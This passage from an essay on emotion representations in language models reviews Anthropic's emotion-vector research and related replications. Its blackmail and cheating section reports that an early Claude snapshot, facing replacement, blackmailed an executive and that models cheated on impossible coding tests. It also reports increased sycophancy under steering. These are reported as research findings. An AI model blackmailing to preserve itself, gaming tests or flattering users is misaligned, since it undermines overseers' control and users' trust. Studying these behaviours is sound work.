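A better experiment would ask a model to reply to several situations in which honesty and kindness conflict. Before each one, the model would read a story that arouses compassion for an unrelated stranger, a neutral story of the same length, or nothing. In separate conversations, it would rate how cruel each truth would be. If the compassionate story made the replies less honest without raising the cruelty ratings, that would point towards a change in the relative weight of honesty and kindness, as with the nurse.

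Language models are better suited than people to a test that compares ratings with choices, because a person's rating and choice can influence each other. A researcher can ask a model each question in a new conversation, where it has no record of its earlier answer, and can repeat both questions hundreds of times.

But a model could pass even this test by playing a role. If a prompt tells it to answer as a compassionate person, it may give kindness more weight because compassionate people do so in its training texts. A researcher could not distinguish this from the effect of an emotion-like state by reading the model's answers alone. She would have to examine or alter the activity inside the model.

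The effect on the answers may matter more to the hospital than its cause. The hospital needs to know if a model is less truthful with people who sound distressed, whether or not the model has anything like compassion. Experiments with prompts can measure this effect, but only for the model and the kind of question they test. In Onen's experiment, joy raised Llama's score and lowered Qwen's, so the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its model.

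## Emotion representations inside a language model

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported finding patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. They could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns.

### Finding 171 emotion vectors

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. An emotion vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept.

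Suppose a model's internal state consisted of only two numbers, called activations. They average (5, 2) on stories about desperate people and (3, 3) on stories about all emotions. The "desperate" vector is the difference, (2, −1). To measure how active it is on a new passage, a researcher multiplies each number in the vector by the matching activation and adds the results. A passage with activations (2, 4) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 0. Steering means adding the vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the passage. The activations become (4, 3), which scores 5.

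Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), explains where the real vectors came from. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded its activations as it read the stories back. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. Anthropic's researchers averaged the activations from the fiftieth word or word-piece onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral conversations.

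Vectors made this way might only detect features of the stories, so the researchers tested them on a large collection of other documents. Each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion. In another test, a user said they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The wording hardly changed, so the vectors must respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

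The main dimension along which the vectors differed also correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could learn much of this arrangement from which words people use in similar ways. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on a different model, much of the arrangement was already present in the fixed numbers the model assigns to words before it takes context into account.

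### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affected what the model said it preferred. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. They turned the choices into Elo scores, a system devised for ranking chess players. On the usual scale:

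probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Two activities with equal scores should each win half the time. If one gains 212 points, it should win about 77% of the time, and if it loses 303 points, about 15%.

The "blissful" vector tended to be more active on activities the model preferred (r = 0.71), and steering with it added an average of 212 points. The "hostile" vector was more active on activities the model avoided (r = −0.74), and steering with it subtracted an average of 303 points. Across all 35 vectors used for steering, the more closely a vector's activity had tracked the model's preferences beforehand, the more steering with it changed them in the same direction (r = 0.85).

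That last result is the strongest part of the experiment, because adding the vectors would not have changed the preferences if the two were only correlated.

### From liking a task to ranking a value

The experiment does not show that emotion vectors change a model's value priorities, partly because many of the comparisons would not reveal those priorities. For example, honesty, kindness and respect for the law all count against defrauding elderly people, so a model that avoids it could rank those three values in any order.

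Another reason is the steering method. Anthropic reports that adding the vector as the model read an option shifted its preference for that option. A change in the weight of a value should affect every option that involves the value. Adding the bliss vector as the model reads a single option is more like making that option look better, which is a change of appraisal.

Suppose the hospital's program has to choose between a frank letter to the nurse's friend and a comforting one that leaves out her brother's pain. With equal weights and the earlier scores for telling the truth and staying silent, the frank letter gets 5.5 and the comforting one 5.0. If steering on the description of the comforting letter raises its kindness score from 8 to 10, its total becomes 6.0 and the program chooses it, even though honesty and kindness still have equal weight.

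A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by applying the vector equally to both descriptions. If it simply makes any description more attractive, both letters should become more appealing and the choice should stay much the same. If it gives kindness more weight, the choice should shift towards the comforting letter. As with emotional prompts, she would also need several such conflicts and separate ratings of how cruel each truth would be.

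Two other papers come closer to measuring values or moral choices. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models with vectors for moral concepts rather than emotions. The models' answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength, and their scores on a short version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire also shifted. Researchers could use Schwartz's questionnaire to test whether a compassion vector changes how important a model says benevolence is, but not what the model would then choose.

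*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) derived vectors from three ways of varying the context of a moral case, one of them emotional, and found that steering a model with them shifted which action it preferred. But, as with emotional prompts, the emotional vector may change how the model interprets the case.

### Blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested unwanted behaviour, such as blackmail. In one simulated scenario, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The test used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

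The "desperate" vector first became active as the model read the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It rose again as the model wrote about how little time Alex had left and chose blackmail. Without steering, the model snapshot blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites a rise to 72% when the model was steered towards desperation and a fall to zero when it was steered away from it.

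Other vectors had less predictable effects. The results for happiness and sadness come from Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), and the rest come from Anthropic's summary.

| Steering | Effect in the blackmail test |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | The model told the whole company about the affair |
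| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| More "happy" or more "sad" | Less blackmail |

Happiness and sadness had the same effect, so valence alone does not explain the results, just as it did not explain how happiness, envy and guilt affected people's answers to moral dilemmas. Under strong anger, the model exposed the affair and so gave up its only means of bargaining for its survival. If anger had simply made survival matter more, blackmail would have remained the better plan, so strong anger probably disrupted the plan.

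Nervousness seems to change the model's response tendency. Anthropic suggests that reducing it removed the model's hesitation, which resembles the Wuhan result, where frightening footage made students more inclined to do nothing. But reducing nervousness might also lower the model's estimate of the risk of blackmail, which would be a change of appraisal.

Desperation could have given survival more weight, made replacement look worse, or made the model more prone to drastic action. As with the nurse and the open medical notes, a researcher could test the last explanation by adding cases in which Alex can survive only by doing nothing.

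In a second set of experiments, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. The model could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test lists, which produced a program that passed the tests but did not work in general. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering towards desperation increased cheating, and steering towards calm reduced it.

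Reducing calm filled the model's text with capital letters and outbursts. Increasing desperation raised its rate of cheating by just as much, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A hospital that checked its program's replies for emotional language could therefore miss such an effect, and asking a model to rate its feelings, as Liu and colleagues did, may not reveal what is influencing its choices.

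Neither test pitted honesty against kindness. The closest result is Williams's report that steering with the "loving" vector increased sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This resembles the nurse's lie to her friend and would matter to a hospital, but it doesn't necessarily show a change in how the model weighs honesty against kindness. Affectionate text in the training data may simply contain little criticism.

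### Tests on other models

Independent researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, so they have had to use models whose internal numbers are public. Hollowell followed the original procedure as closely as possible on Gemma 2 27B, a Google text predictor that had not been further trained to act as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories to the same design. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

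| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation captured by the main dimension | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Match with human ratings of valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Match with human ratings of arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Hollowell counts valence, but not arousal, as replicated because the match for arousal appeared only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers. The emotion families were also unstable. About a third of the emotions changed families when the computer repeated the sorting from a different starting point.

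One of Hollowell's further checks gives a reason not to read too much into a vector's name. At least 52% of the vectors were most active on something that could not express a concept, such as punctuation. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. A vector may still summarise the emotion of the surrounding passage, but a spike at one point in a transcript is weak evidence of what the model is representing there.

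*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested steering, which Hollowell did not, in nine small models. All of them responded in the expected direction. However, the reported changes were in how active the target emotion became inside the model, and they are weak evidence about preferences or misconduct. Hollowell looked at eight recent papers that build on the Anthropic research and found that none had reproduced its full procedure. The evidence on preferences, blackmail and cheating therefore comes mainly from one company's tests of its own model.

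Williams describes two later projects that looked for something like pleasure and displeasure in other models. Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The answers were fairly consistent, and more so in larger models. But the researchers also asked for happiness ratings from 1 to 7, and these had an average correlation of only 0.47 with the choices across 42 models. A model could also answer by predicting which conversation people would expect an assistant to enjoy.

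Han and colleagues avoided emotional language by training a small model to navigate a maze in which one symbol earned a reward and another a penalty. They extracted a vector for each symbol. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions and also tracked success and failure on unrelated questions. Steering the model towards the penalty vector made it backtrack and refuse more often and report less confidence. The same steering worked on a copy that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used a signal that was already in the model.

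This signal had little in common with the main dimension of the emotion vectors. Their similarity was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A model may therefore track how well a task is going largely separately from how it represents pleasant and unpleasant emotions. For research on priorities, the maze signal is closer to an appraisal of progress than to the weight a model gives to any value.

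### Whether an emotion concept is an emotion

Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. The company says its findings do not show that the model feels anything. It compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

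The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters to the text the model is reading or about to write, so they do not work like a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, they represent the child's fear, and afterwards they may return to emotions relevant to Claude's own part in the conversation. Williams reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found the model used the same representations for itself, the user and fictional characters, with no separate set reserved for the assistant.

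Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists who study emotion, think even "functional emotion" is the wrong term. They argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation in light of a person's concerns, and reorganising how the person then thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to flee, and these changes last until the danger has passed.

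They accept that the model responds flexibly to context, but point out that the same human emotion produces varied patterns of brain activity. A single consistent "afraid" vector therefore looks to them more like knowledge of what fear means. This argument is not decisive, because the method guarantees some of the consistency. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be computed however much the stories differ.

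Their argument about reorganisation is stronger. They say the vectors change what the model writes in the same way as any other feature of the context, without narrowing its attention or changing its motivation for a sustained period. The network's structure stays fixed while it runs, but the network can still draw on different parts of a prompt in different circumstances. Researchers could therefore test whether steering towards fear makes a model rely more on threatening details and ignore others. The blackmail and coding results show large changes in behaviour, but they do not show whether the model's use of the prompt changed in this way.

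Williams argues that a state could function as pleasure or displeasure whether or not it is conscious. The vectors meet some minimal conditions for this: they distinguish positive from negative, vary in strength, and respond to situations even when no one asks the model how it feels. But pleasure also makes an animal seek more of something, and displeasure makes it try to stop or escape it. Williams finds little evidence that the main dimension of the emotion vectors has this effect, because the researchers steered with particular emotions and not with that dimension itself. The results could equally reflect preferences, judgements of what is good, or beliefs about how a character feels.

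Others read the findings more generously. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that they make it plausible, though not proven, that emotional organisation, general intelligence and the foundations of consciousness are deeply connected. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from Stanford University's Luo Lab, considers it debatable whether such research can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

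Predicting or changing a model's behaviour does not require knowing whether it feels anything. Arkin's guilt variable disables a robot's weapons although the robot feels nothing, and the "desperate" vector increases cheating whether or not Claude feels desperate. Anthropic proposes monitoring such vectors as an early warning of misconduct, and cautions that training a model to hide emotional expression might only teach it to conceal its internal states. Feeling would matter much more to whether people owe the model anything. According to a view that Williams describes as widely endorsed, a being has interests that others should take into account if it can have pleasant or unpleasant conscious experiences.

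<!-- Note for the editor: the researcher reports that the tool refused the Sofroniew paper and said not to seek it at another address. Nobody has yet settled whether that covers the transformer-circuits copy (S9), so this section does not draw on that page. The preference figures (64 activities, Elo changes, correlations) come from your brief; the rest comes from the other pages. The paper's appendix on how steering changes the reading of an option is therefore missing. If you clear S9, it belongs under "From liking a task to ranking a value". -->
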